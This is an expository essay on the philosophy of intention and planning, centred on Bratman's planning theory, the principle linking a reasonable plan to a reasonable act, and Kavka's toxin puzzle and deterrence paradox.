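# Choosing a plan and acting on it: whether a reasonable plan must be reasonable to carry out

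## Plans, intentions and what they do

In the philosophy of action, an intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later, and a plan is a structured set of intentions, usually with gaps that the agent fills in over time. People judge a plan sensible or foolish when someone makes it, and an action when someone performs it. These judgments usually agree, but philosophers dispute whether carrying out a plan must be reasonable if it was reasonable to choose the plan and to keep it. The answer depends partly on what plans are for. Much of the debate about their purpose starts from the work of Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) developed a "planning theory" that treats intentions as parts of larger, partial plans.

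### Intention, desire and prediction

The word "intention" describes both what people do and what they have in mind to do. A cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving the taste, and the same cook may intend on Monday to make a stew on Friday. The cook wants a better stew and believes that sage will produce one, which seems enough to explain adding it. Such cases tempt philosophers to do without intention as a separate state of mind. On Monday, though, there is no action yet for a want and a belief to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. Bratman begins with these future-directed intentions and asks what they do in a person's life before asking what they consist of.

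Intentions are more than desires. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observed that he could, without being irrational, want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he could not do both. Intending both, with the same knowledge, would be a mistake. An intention is also more than a strong desire, since a person can want one thing more than any other option and still be thinking it over, and a person with two equally attractive options can settle on one without coming to want it more.

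An intention also differs from a forecast. Davidson's *Intending* (1978) illustrates this with a sailor who sees a squall coming and intends to reef the mainsail, that is, to shorten it so that the wind has less to push on. His reasons are that it would be a shame to capsize and that reefing will prevent it. These reasons for reefing are not by themselves evidence that he will reef. For that, one would also need facts about him, for example that he has noticed the squall and cares about the boat. Davidson also argued that people can intend things they are not confident of achieving. Someone who presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten will be legible, but if they are, he has made them intentionally.

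Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something entails believing that one will do it. H. P. Grice imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. His listener is baffled, and Grice took such cases to show that intending, in the strict sense, requires being sure that one will act. Davidson thought the man had spoken truly and merely misled his listener. Many philosophers accept that intending entails believing, and some identify the intention with a belief. Even if they are right, a person can believe that she will do something without intending to do it. A smoker who has failed to give up five times can reasonably predict that she will smoke tomorrow without having settled on doing so.

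### Why agents plan

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons to decide in advance even when a decision could wait until the moment of action. The first is that deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce when the time comes to act. A driver approaching a motorway junction has little time to compare routes, but if she chose one at breakfast, she can rely on thinking she did in better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some situations also distort deliberation, and an earlier decision can be better in those cases too.

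The second answer is that plans help people coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times. Two people can meet for a meal only if each can count on the other to turn up. Similarly, a student who enrols in the first year of a two-year course spends money and effort that make sense only if she also attends the second, so she needs some reason now to think that she will. Bratman described the ability to settle on coordinating plans as "a kind of universal means", because it helps with very different goals. The argument for planning therefore rests less on what people want than on their limits and their dependence on one another. An agent who could think instantly and without effort, and had nobody to coordinate with, would have much less use for planning.

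### The Sunday flight

Bratman gives the example of a traveller in a hotel who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport. These gaps do no harm, because he has settled the part that other things depend on, including his spouse's plans for meeting him, and he can decide the rest later.

Because he intends to fly on Sunday, he has to work out how to get to the airport. Someone who merely likes the idea of being home does not. He could take the afternoon limousine, a cab or a bus. But he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, and the limousine would clash with the meeting, so he rules it out before comparing his options, without weighing its comfort against the pleasure of seeing his friend. Bratman calls this function of prior intentions a "filter of admissibility".

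The traveller can still take a cab or a bus after the friend has gone, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard measure of an option is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, minus any certain cost. If catching the flight is worth 500 dollars to him and missing it is worth nothing, a 5-dollar bus with a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time has an expected value of 0.90 × 500 − 5 = 445 dollars. A 40-dollar cab with a 99 per cent chance has an expected value of 0.99 × 500 − 40 = 455 dollars, so he should take the cab.

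Suppose he decides to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he goes to find one, normally without reconsidering whether to go home tonight or whether a bus would do. This control over conduct is another distinguishing feature of intention. His desire to be home is one of several influences on him, but if he intends to leave at six, he will normally at least try to.

### Consistency, coherence and stability

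Plans support coordination well only if they meet certain demands. The first is consistency, which Bratman states in a weak and a strong form. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go together into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if she could also carry out that whole plan given that everything she believes is true. Taking a limousine and meeting a friend on the same afternoon are not contradictory in themselves, but the traveller cannot do both given what he believes about the times, so the pair fails the strong test. Coordination depends on strong consistency because a plan has to work in the world the planner believes she is in.

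Bratman tested this demand with the case of an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to guide a missile into a target, which is difficult, and hitting either target earns a reward. He knows that the machines are linked and that both will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same moment. Trying for both is a sensible strategy, and if he hits the first target by skill, he surely hits it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do that very thing, he would have to intend to hit the first target. He would also have to intend to hit the second, since the two attempts are alike in every way that matters. He would then have two intentions that he knows cannot both succeed, yet he has done nothing irrational. Bratman concluded that the player intends only to try for each target.

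According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions without quite being them. Another option is to say that the player intends both hits, and that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency. The choice makes little difference to ordinary planning, because inconsistent intentions cause problems when people arrange other plans around them, and the player is not arranging the rest of his evening around hitting either target.

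The second demand is means-end coherence. A person who intends an end, and believes that she must now settle on some means to achieve it, must either settle on the means or give up the end. A plan can stay vague for as long as the missing details can wait, so on Friday the traveller can leave his transport open. But suppose he believes that cabs for Sunday must be booked by noon on Saturday. If noon arrives and he still intends both to fly and to go by cab, but doesn't intend to book one, his plan is incoherent. He can restore coherence by booking the cab, changing to the bus or staying another night.

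The last demand is stability. A person who has settled a question can reconsider it, but will normally leave it settled. A traveller who reconsidered his flight every hour would lose the time that planning was meant to save him, and his spouse could hardly rely on him. But if he learns that no plane will leave on Sunday, he has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what he believes he cannot do. Much new information bears on a plan without ruling it out, and it is hard to say when a person who receives such information may reasonably keep his plan without reconsidering it.

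Bratman at first defended the demands by arguing that agents who meet them get more of what they rationally want over the long run. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that there are any such demands beyond the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. On their view, the traveller who never books goes wrong because he will miss a flight he had reason to catch, and the lack of fit between his intentions is not a separate fault. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) still held that there are pragmatic reasons for being a planner, but he conceded that these do not fully explain the force of the demands on a particular occasion. He explained the rest by appealing to self-governance, on the grounds that the demands track some of the conditions under which a planning agent governs her own life. The problem about carrying out plans also arises from the gap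 he was trying to close, between the value of planning in general and the authority of one plan at one moment.

### Intention as an interim report

Davidson gave intentions a smaller role. He first hoped to explain intention entirely through actions and the desires and beliefs behind them, but later saw that this could not account for intentions for the future. In *Intending* he identified them with a kind of judgement. To want something sweet is, roughly, to judge that eating a thing is good in so far as it is sweet. That judgement does not settle whether to eat it, since it may also be poisonous. An intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action of a certain sort is desirable, given everything the agent believes about the future.

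Davidson's example is an intention to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow. He will not eat it if he is not hungry, but it would be less accurate to say only that he intends to eat it if he is hungry. The plain intention implies the conditional one, but it also rests on his belief that he will be hungry, even though that belief is not part of what he intends. An intention for the future is therefore "like an interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs. It need not resemble a resolve or a commitment, and Davidson saw no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

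Much of this is hard to dispute. Nobody should force down a large breakfast while feeling sick just because he decided to the night before. Bratman objected that comparing an intention to an interim report makes it easy to overlook what happens between the decision and the act. We make other plans that depend on the intention, and reconsidering it takes time and may disrupt them. Unlike an interim report, an intention should therefore have some staying power of its own, beyond whatever strength its original reasons still have.

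Davidson's view can partly answer this. An agent who remembers last night's verdict can use it as a premise this morning, so remembering a judgement is enough for some coordination. The view does worse where the options are equally good. Suppose a woman judges the nine o'clock and ten o'clock trains equally convenient. Her friend can learn which train to meet from her decision to take the nine o'clock, but not from that judgement. If intending to take a train is judging it better than the other, she cannot intend to take either. If it is only judging it no worse than the other, she could intend to take both. Bratman pressed this dilemma against Davidson, and it is good evidence that settling a question involves more than judging the merits of the options.

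### Three links between plan and action

People use "following through" for several relations between a plan and the act that fulfils it. One is causal, as when a traveller's intention to leave at six causes the traveller to leave at six. But for the act to be intentional, the intention has to cause it in the right way. If a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, his intention has caused the movement he intended, but he has not shaken intentionally.

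Another relation is expectation. The traveller normally expects to take the flight, and his spouse, who knows his plan, expects him to take it and drives out to meet him. The test of an expectation is whether the event occurs.

The last relation is between the reasonableness of the plan and the reasonableness of the act. A plan can cause an act, or someone can correctly expect the act, without the act being reasonable. A man who has heard that the airport is shut may still go to the cab rank out of sheer momentum. The smoker may predict accurately that she will smoke, but that doesn't make smoking sensible. Conversely, someone may abandon a plan through weakness when completing it would have been entirely reasonable.

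Hinchman (2017) describes a puzzle about this last relation. By intending today to do something tomorrow, a person seems to make it rational for her to follow through, even if she would drop the plan if she reconsidered it. But she acts tomorrow, and one would expect her point of view then to determine what it is rational for her to do. Bratman argues from the plan to the act in two steps. If it was reasonable to form the intention, and has since been reasonable not to reconsider it, then it is reasonable to have the intention when the time comes. If it is reasonable to have the intention, it is reasonable to act on it. The question here is whether a reasonable plan always makes the act reasonable in this way.

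## The principle that a reasonable plan must be reasonable to carry out

Bratman's argument from plan to act matters most where a fresh choice would go against the plan. In one of his examples, a man decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, but when he arrives, the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money with him. Suppose the play is worth 60 dollars to him and he expected to pay 30, for a gain of 30. The concert, in a hall next door, offered a gain of 28. The theatre ticket turns out to cost 35, so his gain falls to 25. If he were choosing from scratch, he would now pick the concert. But he would be only 3 dollars better off, and the time and trouble of rethinking his plan in the queue would outweigh that.

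It was reasonable for him to form the intention, because the play looked like the better choice given everything he knew then. It has since been reasonable not to reconsider, because a habit of not reconsidering over small surprises serves him well over the years. It is therefore reasonable for him, at the box office, to intend to see the play. If it is reasonable to intend to see it, it is reasonable to see it, so he makes no mistake in buying the ticket. The argument would fail if he had picked the play carelessly, or if he had heard that the lead actor was ill and unreasonably failed to reconsider.

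### Bratman's three versions

Bratman gave the argument in this form in 1992 and referred readers to chapters 4 to 6 of his 1987 book for the details. Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, reconstructs the book's position as a set of principles. Under the principle that connects intention to action, if it is rational for a person to intend to do something now, and she carries out that intention, it is rational for her to do it. The other principles concern when an intention is rational. If she forms it by deliberating, any intentions she took for granted must also be rational, and she must rationally think the act at least as well supported as the relevant alternatives. If she has simply kept an earlier intention, it is rational if and only if it was rational to form it and has been rational since not to reconsider it.

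The words "if and only if" make the book's version stricter than the 1992 argument, which supports the conditional in only one direction. On Livingston's reconstruction, an intention with a bad origin stays irrational as long as the person merely keeps it, even if it was sensible not to reconsider it. Bratman called this kind of theory "historical" because it makes a person's rationality today depend on how she came to have her intention.

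Livingston also points out that Bratman was assessing the agent, and that an assessment of the act can differ. Good habits of reconsideration are imperfect and occasionally lead someone to miss a change that should have altered her plan. Her act is then irrational given her reasons at that moment, yet she may be rational in performing it. A plan can therefore be reasonable to carry out even when something else would be better, as it was for the man at the theatre, who would have done slightly better at the concert.

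In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (first published in 1998), Bratman (1999) called his later version the linking principle. Under this principle, it is rational to form a plan only if it would be rational to carry it out in the circumstances the agent planned for. The principle has no separate condition about reconsideration because it covers only those circumstances. It does not apply to the theatre case, since the man had not planned for a 35-dollar ticket.

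Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, paraphrases the linking principle differently: someone who rationally plans to do something in certain circumstances should not suppose, when she plans it, that she will fail to do it in them. This version concerns what she will do rather than what it would be reasonable for her to do. It therefore rules out a case that the version about reasonableness allows, in which a man who knows his own weakness sensibly plans to refuse dessert while suspecting that he will give in. Hinchman (2014), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, suggests that such a person need not expect to succeed, but must at least be able to expect that giving in would depart from what was then rational for him.

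### The standard view

In the same chapter, Bratman set the linking principle beside what he called the standard view, that an action is rational only if the agent's evaluation at the time of action favours it among the options then open. Under the linking principle, a plan is rational only if carrying it out would be rational. Together, the two imply that a plan is rational only if the agent's later evaluations will favour each step. She therefore has to predict how she will rank her options and choose only among plans she would still favour. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. An agent who keeps the linking principle but gives up the standard view can instead choose the best plan and stick to it, which they call resolute choice.

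Bratman's example of Ann, as Alberts retells it, makes it hard to accept both principles. Before dinner Ann prefers one beer and an evening with a good book to several beers and no reading. After the first beer she prefers a second. Later in the evening her original preference returns, and she knows all this in advance. If both principles hold, she cannot rationally plan to stop at one beer, because at the table she will prefer another. Most people would think the plan sensible. Bratman agreed, and he proposed loosening the standard view so that whether she would later be glad to have kept to the plan also bears on what it is rational for her to do at the table.

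Alberts's paper leaves it less clear whether Bratman also kept the linking principle. According to Alberts, Bratman recommends that a rational agent accept money for intending to drink a mild poison and then, once paid, decline to drink it. An agent who foresaw this would rationally form a plan that she knew would be irrational to carry out, which the linking principle excludes. Hinchman reads Bratman as holding that she cannot form the intention at all, because she expects that she would not regret abandoning it. Hinchman's reading fits a defender of the linking principle and is more likely to be correct.

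### From plan to act, and from act to plan

Anyone who accepts the principle can defend an act on the ground that it carries out a reasonable plan. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) imagines a homeowner who offers someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn during the ten weeks he will be away. Before she agrees, mowing is not worth the effort to her. Once she has sincerely agreed, mowing seems to have become rational, and nobody would normally call her irrational if she mowed because she had intended to. The example does not isolate the effect of her intention, since she has also made an agreement, and many people think that agreements create obligations of their own.

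One can also use the principle to reject a plan that would be unreasonable to carry out. Suppose a woman is thinking of lending her brother 500 dollars, and plans to sue him if he has not repaid her by June. She knows that a lawsuit would cost more than 500 dollars and that the prospect of one would not make her stubborn brother repay her. Since suing him in June would be unreasonable, planning now to sue him is unreasonable too, and she should decide whether to lend him the money on the assumption that she will not sue.

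The principle can be used in two directions, because "if the plan is reasonable, the act is reasonable" is logically equivalent to "if the act is not reasonable, the plan is not reasonable". It therefore cannot settle a case in which the plan looks reasonable and the act does not. Mintoff borrows such a case from Howard Sobel, who imagined someone being offered a nickel, paid at once, for intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. The recipient keeps the nickel whether or not he hands over the pencil. Mintoff thinks a rational agent could form the intention, and concludes that handing over the pencil must then have become rational, because "a rational agent does not intend to do irrational things". A sceptic can accept the quoted sentence and argue that handing over the pencil is irrational, since it is a small bother that gains nothing, so no rational agent could have intended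 it.

The philosopher David Gauthier changed his mind about a case of this kind. According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier meant his 1984 theory to count some threats of retaliation and some assurances of cooperation as rational both to make and to fulfil. He meant his 1994 theory to count only the assurances. He had first accepted both making and fulfilling such threats, and later rejected both. Each position is consistent with the principle.

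### Coherence and ability

The principle differs from the demand for means-end coherence. The woman with the 500 dollars may have found a lawyer, set aside his fee and put the date in her diary. Her intentions are then coherent, but it is still unreasonable for her to plan the lawsuit. The traveller who has not booked his cab has incoherent intentions, although there is nothing unreasonable about flying home, and he can fix the incoherence at once by changing his intentions. The linking principle compares a plan made at one time with an act at another, and the woman cannot satisfy it by making further arrangements for the lawsuit.

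The principle also requires more than the ability to act. The woman can sue her brother, but when June comes she will have good reason not to.

Some ways of guaranteeing an act fall outside the principle. Sobel imagined a person who uses an effort of will to keep herself from answering the door, and it binds her as completely as handcuffs would. Staying put is then the only thing she can do, and in that sense the best. Mintoff objects that her state is no longer an intention. She may desperately want to open the door, she cannot reconsider, and she does not use her condition as a basis for planning further steps, as a planner would. An intention leaves the act up to the agent when the time comes, and it makes sense to ask whether carrying it out is reasonable only if the act is up to her.

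### Three arguments for the principle

One argument starts from what people think about when they make plans.

1. In deciding whether to intend to do something later, a person asks whether to do it later.
2. She answers by weighing the reasons for and against doing it in the circumstances she expects.
3. If she reasonably settles on the plan, those reasons support the act at least as well as any alternative.
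4. If the circumstances are as she expected, and she cares about the same things, those reasons still hold when the time comes.
5. So it is then reasonable for her to do it.

This describes ordinary planning well. The man who chose the theatre thought about plays and concerts, not about the merits of being in one state of mind or another. The pencil offer is a harder case for the argument, because the nickel is a reason to intend to hand over the pencil but not a reason to hand it over. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, explains why it is tempting to count such reasons. When the reward is large, one has an excellent reason to form the intention, and forming an intention seems much easier than many things people do for far less.

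*Reasons to Intend* replies by comparing intention with belief, distinguishing standard reasons for an attitude from non-standard ones. Evidence that it will rain is a standard reason to believe that it will. A prize for believing it is a non-standard reason, since the prize has no bearing on the weather. Likewise, the standard reasons for intending to do something are reasons for doing it, and the benefit of merely having the intention is a non-standard reason. The comparison explains why people do not ordinarily plan by considering the benefits of having an intention. It does not show that a non-standard reason could never make an intention reasonable, so the argument is secure only for plans that people make by considering the planned act.

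A different argument turns on sincerity.

1. A person cannot reasonably intend to do what she is convinced she will not do.
2. If she foresees that she will have conclusive reason against an act, and expects to recognise this and be guided by it, she is convinced that she will not do it.
3. So she cannot reasonably intend it.

Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something think, roughly, that they are going to do it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* illustrates his point with a man who says his retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. How much belief intending requires is open to dispute. Alberts reports a scale by Louis Moses with four beliefs, from weakest to strongest: that one can do the thing, that there is some chance one will, that one probably will, and that one will. Moses thought the first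 was probably too little and the last probably too much. If the first were enough, the argument's first premise would fail, since the woman believes she can sue, but the premise holds if intending requires believing there is at least some chance that one will act.

The sincerity argument has a larger gap in its second premise, which applies only to people who expect to behave reasonably. Suppose the woman knows that she is proud, and is quite sure that she will sue in June out of pride, whatever it costs. She can then intend the lawsuit with complete sincerity. Her plan is faulty because the reasons for suing do not support it. The argument from deliberation identifies that fault directly, so it supports the principle better.

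A third argument appeals to the usefulness of planning. Livingston presents Bratman's theory as an answer to a dilemma. People cannot foresee all the circumstances in which they will act, so if they stuck to their plans whatever happened, they would do many foolish things. But if they dropped a plan whenever they reconsidered it and judged against it, only their reasoning at the moment of action would count, and planning would be a waste of time. Livingston illustrates the need to plan ahead with a Parisian who waits until the end of July to think about his summer holiday and by then has a real problem.

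Planning helps such a person only if he can rely in July on what he decided in March. Bratman adds that organised activity depends on people predicting their own actions, even though the mechanisms behind their behaviour are complex and they understand them poorly. If a sound plan did not support its steps, a reasonable person would need a new case for each one, and neither he nor anyone else could rely on the plan. Since planning is worthwhile, the argument concludes, a sound plan must support its steps.

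This shows that sound plans must support their steps as a rule, but a plan can be generally useful without supporting every step. The Parisian would also be predictable if he had a firm habit of going where he had booked, whether or not going was always reasonable. Tenenbaum goes further and denies that intentions for the future have any role in the theory of instrumental rationality, the theory of how to pursue one's ends. He argues that if we properly understand action and instrumental reasoning, we need no special requirements on intentions. Bratman himself accepted that someone should reconsider a plan if it becomes obvious to her that dropping it is worth the trouble, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement.

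### New facts and changed values

How far a plan is protected from reconsideration depends on what the person has learned. Bratman separates discoveries that compel her to reconsider, such as learning that she cannot do what she planned, from those that normally give her no cause to, such as finding another reason in the plan's favour. The more expensive theatre ticket falls between the two, as does the news, when the man is near the theatre, that a string quartet is also playing that night. The linking principle does not cover these cases because he did not plan for them, but the 1992 argument does, through its condition that it has been reasonable not to reconsider. If he does reconsider and decides on the quartet, the old plan no longer binds him. Hinchman describes this as the earlier point of view losing its authority.

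A change in values can make it reasonable to abandon a plan. Suppose a man books a week's shooting in January for October, and over the summer he comes to believe that killing animals for sport is wrong. He may reasonably stay at home even if the weather, the price and the company are all as he expected, because the presumption against reopening a plan holds only while the planner's relevant beliefs and desires stay the same. On Bratman's account, as Alberts reports it, even the resolute chooser follows through only if he has learned nothing unanticipated and his basic values have not changed.

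The case would be harder if the man had known in January what he would come to believe. October would then bring exactly the circumstances he had planned for, and the linking principle would apply. Whether it was reasonable to book would depend on whether his January values or his October values decide if going is reasonable. On the standard view the October values decide, so he should not have booked. Ann's second beer raises the same question, except that her change of mind lasts only as long as a dinner.

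### Ties and foolish plans

When two options are equally good, planning to take one adds little to the reasonableness of taking it. Mintoff defines a rational act as one that a person has at least as much reason to do as any alternative. If the nine o'clock and ten o'clock trains are equally convenient, taking either is rational by this definition before the traveller has decided anything. If she then plans to take the nine o'clock, she acts reasonably in taking it, as the linking principle requires, but the principle does not imply that switching to the ten o'clock would be unreasonable. If a friend has since arranged to meet the earlier train, ordinary reasons favour taking it. The case is harder when nothing has changed except that she has made a plan. Altner suggests that where reasons under-determine a choice, a person's earlier self may sometimes have rational authority over the self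 who acts. This claim is stronger than the linking principle and needs its own argument.

The converse of the principle is false, because a plan can be reasonable to finish without having been reasonable to make. A walker foolishly sets out across a mountain in poor weather with too little food. Two thirds of the way over, he is closer to the village ahead than to the one behind, so it is sensible to keep going. By finishing the walk, he reasonably carries out his plan, but that does not mean it was reasonable to make the plan.

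Livingston discusses a harder example from Bratman's book. A politician in a televised debate has prepared an attack on his opponent, then hears the opponent argue very effectively on the same point. He has no time to think the plan through, he knows his lines by heart, and improvising could go badly, so he reasonably decides not to reconsider. Suppose the attack was a poor idea from the start. If the reasonable decision not to reconsider were enough to make his intention rational, a bad plan would have become a good one just because he was too busy to examine it. Bratman called this "bootstrapping", and the historical principle of 1987 blocks it by requiring that the intention was rational to form in the first place.

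The walker avoids this verdict if he stops on the ridge, compares the distances and decides to go on. He then has a new intention, which rests on good reasons and doesn't depend on his foolish decision that morning. If he goes on without thinking, he does the same sensible thing, but on Livingston's reconstruction he is still acting on an irrational intention. The verdict seems severe for the politician, who cannot stop and think, since an adviser in the studio who knew everything he knew might well tell him to carry on. Bratman's distinction between assessing an act and assessing the agent makes the verdict less severe. Going ahead may be the best option the politician has left, even though his original choice of that attack remains open to criticism.

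## When it pays to intend what it would not pay to do

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a better-known case of the same kind as Howard Sobel's offer of a nickel for intending to hand over a pencil. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin. The money will reach her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind.

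Her first plan is to intend to drink the toxin, collect the million and pour the toxin away. But if that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink the toxin. At most, she intends to intend to drink it. She then considers actually drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But drinking it cannot be necessary, because by the afternoon she will already have the money or have missed it. Kavka leaves her close to midnight, gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

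Suppose she would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid the illness. The four combinations are then worth the following amounts to her, in dollars:

| | Drinks the toxin | Does not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Does not intend at midnight to drink | −1,000 | 0 |

Intending to drink makes her a million dollars better off whether or not she drinks, and not drinking makes her 1,000 dollars better off whether or not she had the intention. If she could choose her intention and her act separately, she would intend to drink and then not drink. But she cannot plan on that combination, because someone who plans at midnight not to drink lacks the intention and gets nothing.

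### A threat that would be wrong to carry out

The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear weapons. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation, N, that believes only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. N must really intend to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so N recognises conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

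To see why N might still form the intention, suppose the attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, so the expected harm is 0.50 × 100 = 50 units. With the intention, the chance is 1 per cent, so even if N would certainly retaliate, the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2 units. The intention is therefore very useful, although acting on it would double the harm done by an attack.

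Kavka used the term "autonomous effects" for the effects an intention has whether or not anyone carries it out. Deterring the rival is an autonomous effect of N's intention, and the million dollars is an autonomous effect of intending to drink. Most intentions matter mainly because of the acts they lead to, so people usually judge an intention by the act. A man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. The same goes for conditional intentions, such as intending to kill a neighbour if he delivers another insult. But N forms its intention to prevent the situation in which it would have to act, and it may have no desire to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong.

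But N's leaders might be unable to form this intention. A good and rational leader would treat the moral reasons against retaliation as conclusive, and would not be disposed to act against them. Kavka concluded that such a leader might have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Alternatively, she could hand over control to vengeful people or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka answered the objection that bluffing would be easier than self-corruption by saying that she could bluff while she tried to acquire the intention.

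The toxin case removes two complications. Nobody else suffers if the woman drinks, so her problem does not depend on a conflict between morality and self-interest. And if a threat succeeds, the occasion to carry it out never arises, whereas the afternoon for drinking arrives even if she has already earned the million by intending to drink. But the moral and practical problems may be closely related. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, argued that if an agent's aims are urgent enough, pursuing them in a practically irrational way would be morally wrong, so the two problems become one.

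### Three claims that cannot all be true

The toxin case brings the linking principle and the standard view into conflict with a third claim, which one might call the results principle: it is rational to form an intention if forming it has the best results. The linking principle allows a plan only if carrying it out as planned would be rational, and the standard view judges an act by the agent's evaluation when she acts. Each of the three claims seems plausible on its own, but together they lead to a contradiction:

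1. If the woman forms the intention to drink, she ends up with at least 999,000 dollars. If she does not, she ends up with at most nothing. By the results principle, it is rational to form the intention.
2. The afternoon is exactly as she expected. By the linking principle, it must then be rational to drink.
3. That afternoon, drinking would cost her 1,000 dollars' worth of illness and gain her nothing. Her evaluation favours not drinking, so by the standard view it is not rational to drink.

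Any two of the claims are consistent. Someone who gives up the standard view can say it is rational both to form the intention and to drink. Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice, take this position. In a passage that Mintoff quotes, Gauthier says that a commitment can be rational even if keeping it is worse than breaking it, provided that keeping it leaves the agent better off than if she had made no commitment. The woman's commitment passes this test, because 999,000 dollars is better than nothing.

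Someone who gives up the linking principle can say that forming the intention is rational but drinking the toxin is irrational. Levy (2009) takes this position in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, where he calls the combination "rational irrationality" and notes that Parfit also accepts it. In 1978, Kavka rejected a moral version of the linking principle, arguing that N's intention is right and the retaliation is wrong. Lewis sided with him against Gauthier.

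If we give up the results principle, we can say that both the intention and the act are irrational. Bratman holds a moderate version of this view, on which autonomous benefits count in favour of an intention only if the agent can expect that carrying it out would be rational.

One might try to keep all three claims by applying the results principle only to intentions a person can form. If the woman cannot intend to drink, the principle does not require her to form that intention, and the contradiction disappears. Levy points out that an intention might be rational even if it is impossible to form. But if rational people are the only ones who cannot form the intention, the restriction exempts the people whose conduct the principle was meant to guide.

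### Must a reason to intend be a reason to act?

The most direct argument against the results principle is that the million dollars is the wrong kind of reason, because, the argument goes, a person who forms an intention by deliberating can base it only on reasons for the intended act. In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports that Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah both defend this position. The million gives the woman an excellent reason to want the intention, and perhaps to hire a hypnotist to implant it, but hiring a hypnotist is a different act with its own costs and benefits. Levy reports that Bratman made a similar distinction in his 1987 book, concluding that she has good reason to cause herself to have the intention but no good reason to intend to drink.

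This explains why a bigger reward would not help. If the billionaire offered ten million dollars, the woman would want the intention even more, but she would have no more reason to drink. If he offered 2,000 dollars for drinking, she could form the intention at once, because drinking would leave her 1,000 dollars better off. Kavka, like others who have discussed reasons to intend, compares intention with belief, arguing that reasons for action limit what a person can intend just as evidence limits what she can believe.

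Gauthier rejected the comparison. In a passage that Levy quotes, he accepted that the benefits of believing something are irrelevant to whether it is true, but thought it plausible that the benefits of an intention could justify both forming it and carrying it out. What someone does tomorrow often depends on what she decides tonight, whereas whether it rains tomorrow does not depend on what she believes tonight. But this difference shows only that an intention need not rest on evidence, not that a reward for having the intention is a good reason to have it.

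Rudy-Hiller collects three attempts to find ordinary cases in which autonomous benefits justify intentions. Randolph Clarke and James Morauta describe someone who chooses between two options now so that she can stop thinking about them and get on with important work. Thomas Pink describes someone who forms one intention rather than another because it is more likely to stay firm, and she wants what she later does to match what she intends. Gauthier describes someone who intends to return a favour because sincerely saying so is the only way to get help now.

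A defender of the view has some reply to each example. Peace of mind is a reason to decide now, but it may not favour either option. The firmness of an intention affects whether the person will complete the act, so it may also count as a reason for choosing that act. The case of the returned favour is too similar to the toxin case to settle the dispute, since a critic can doubt that anyone could sincerely intend to return a favour she saw no reason to return. Rudy-Hiller concedes that the examples do not conclusively refute the view.

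Ties provide a clearer counterexample. Suppose a traveller finds tomorrow's nine o'clock and ten o'clock trains equally convenient, and someone offers her five dollars if, at noon today, she intends to take the nine o'clock. She can surely settle on the nine o'clock to get the money, even though the money is not a reason to take that train. Her intention does not seem irrational, and she will not be tempted to change it.

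On a weaker view, autonomous benefits may help to justify an intention, but only if there will also be adequate reason to do what one intends. The traveller has adequate reason to take the nine o'clock, whereas the woman has no reason to drink and a good reason not to. The results principle can then decide only between intentions that would be reasonable to carry out. This view fits both cases better than either the full results principle or a ban on considering autonomous benefits at all.

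### Why she cannot simply intend to drink

Whether she can form the intention at all is a separate question, since people can do many irrational things. Kavka argues that forming the intention would be easy if intentions were commands people gave themselves, because she could give the command at midnight. But he thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. She has no reason to drink and a substantial reason not to, so she cannot form the intention.

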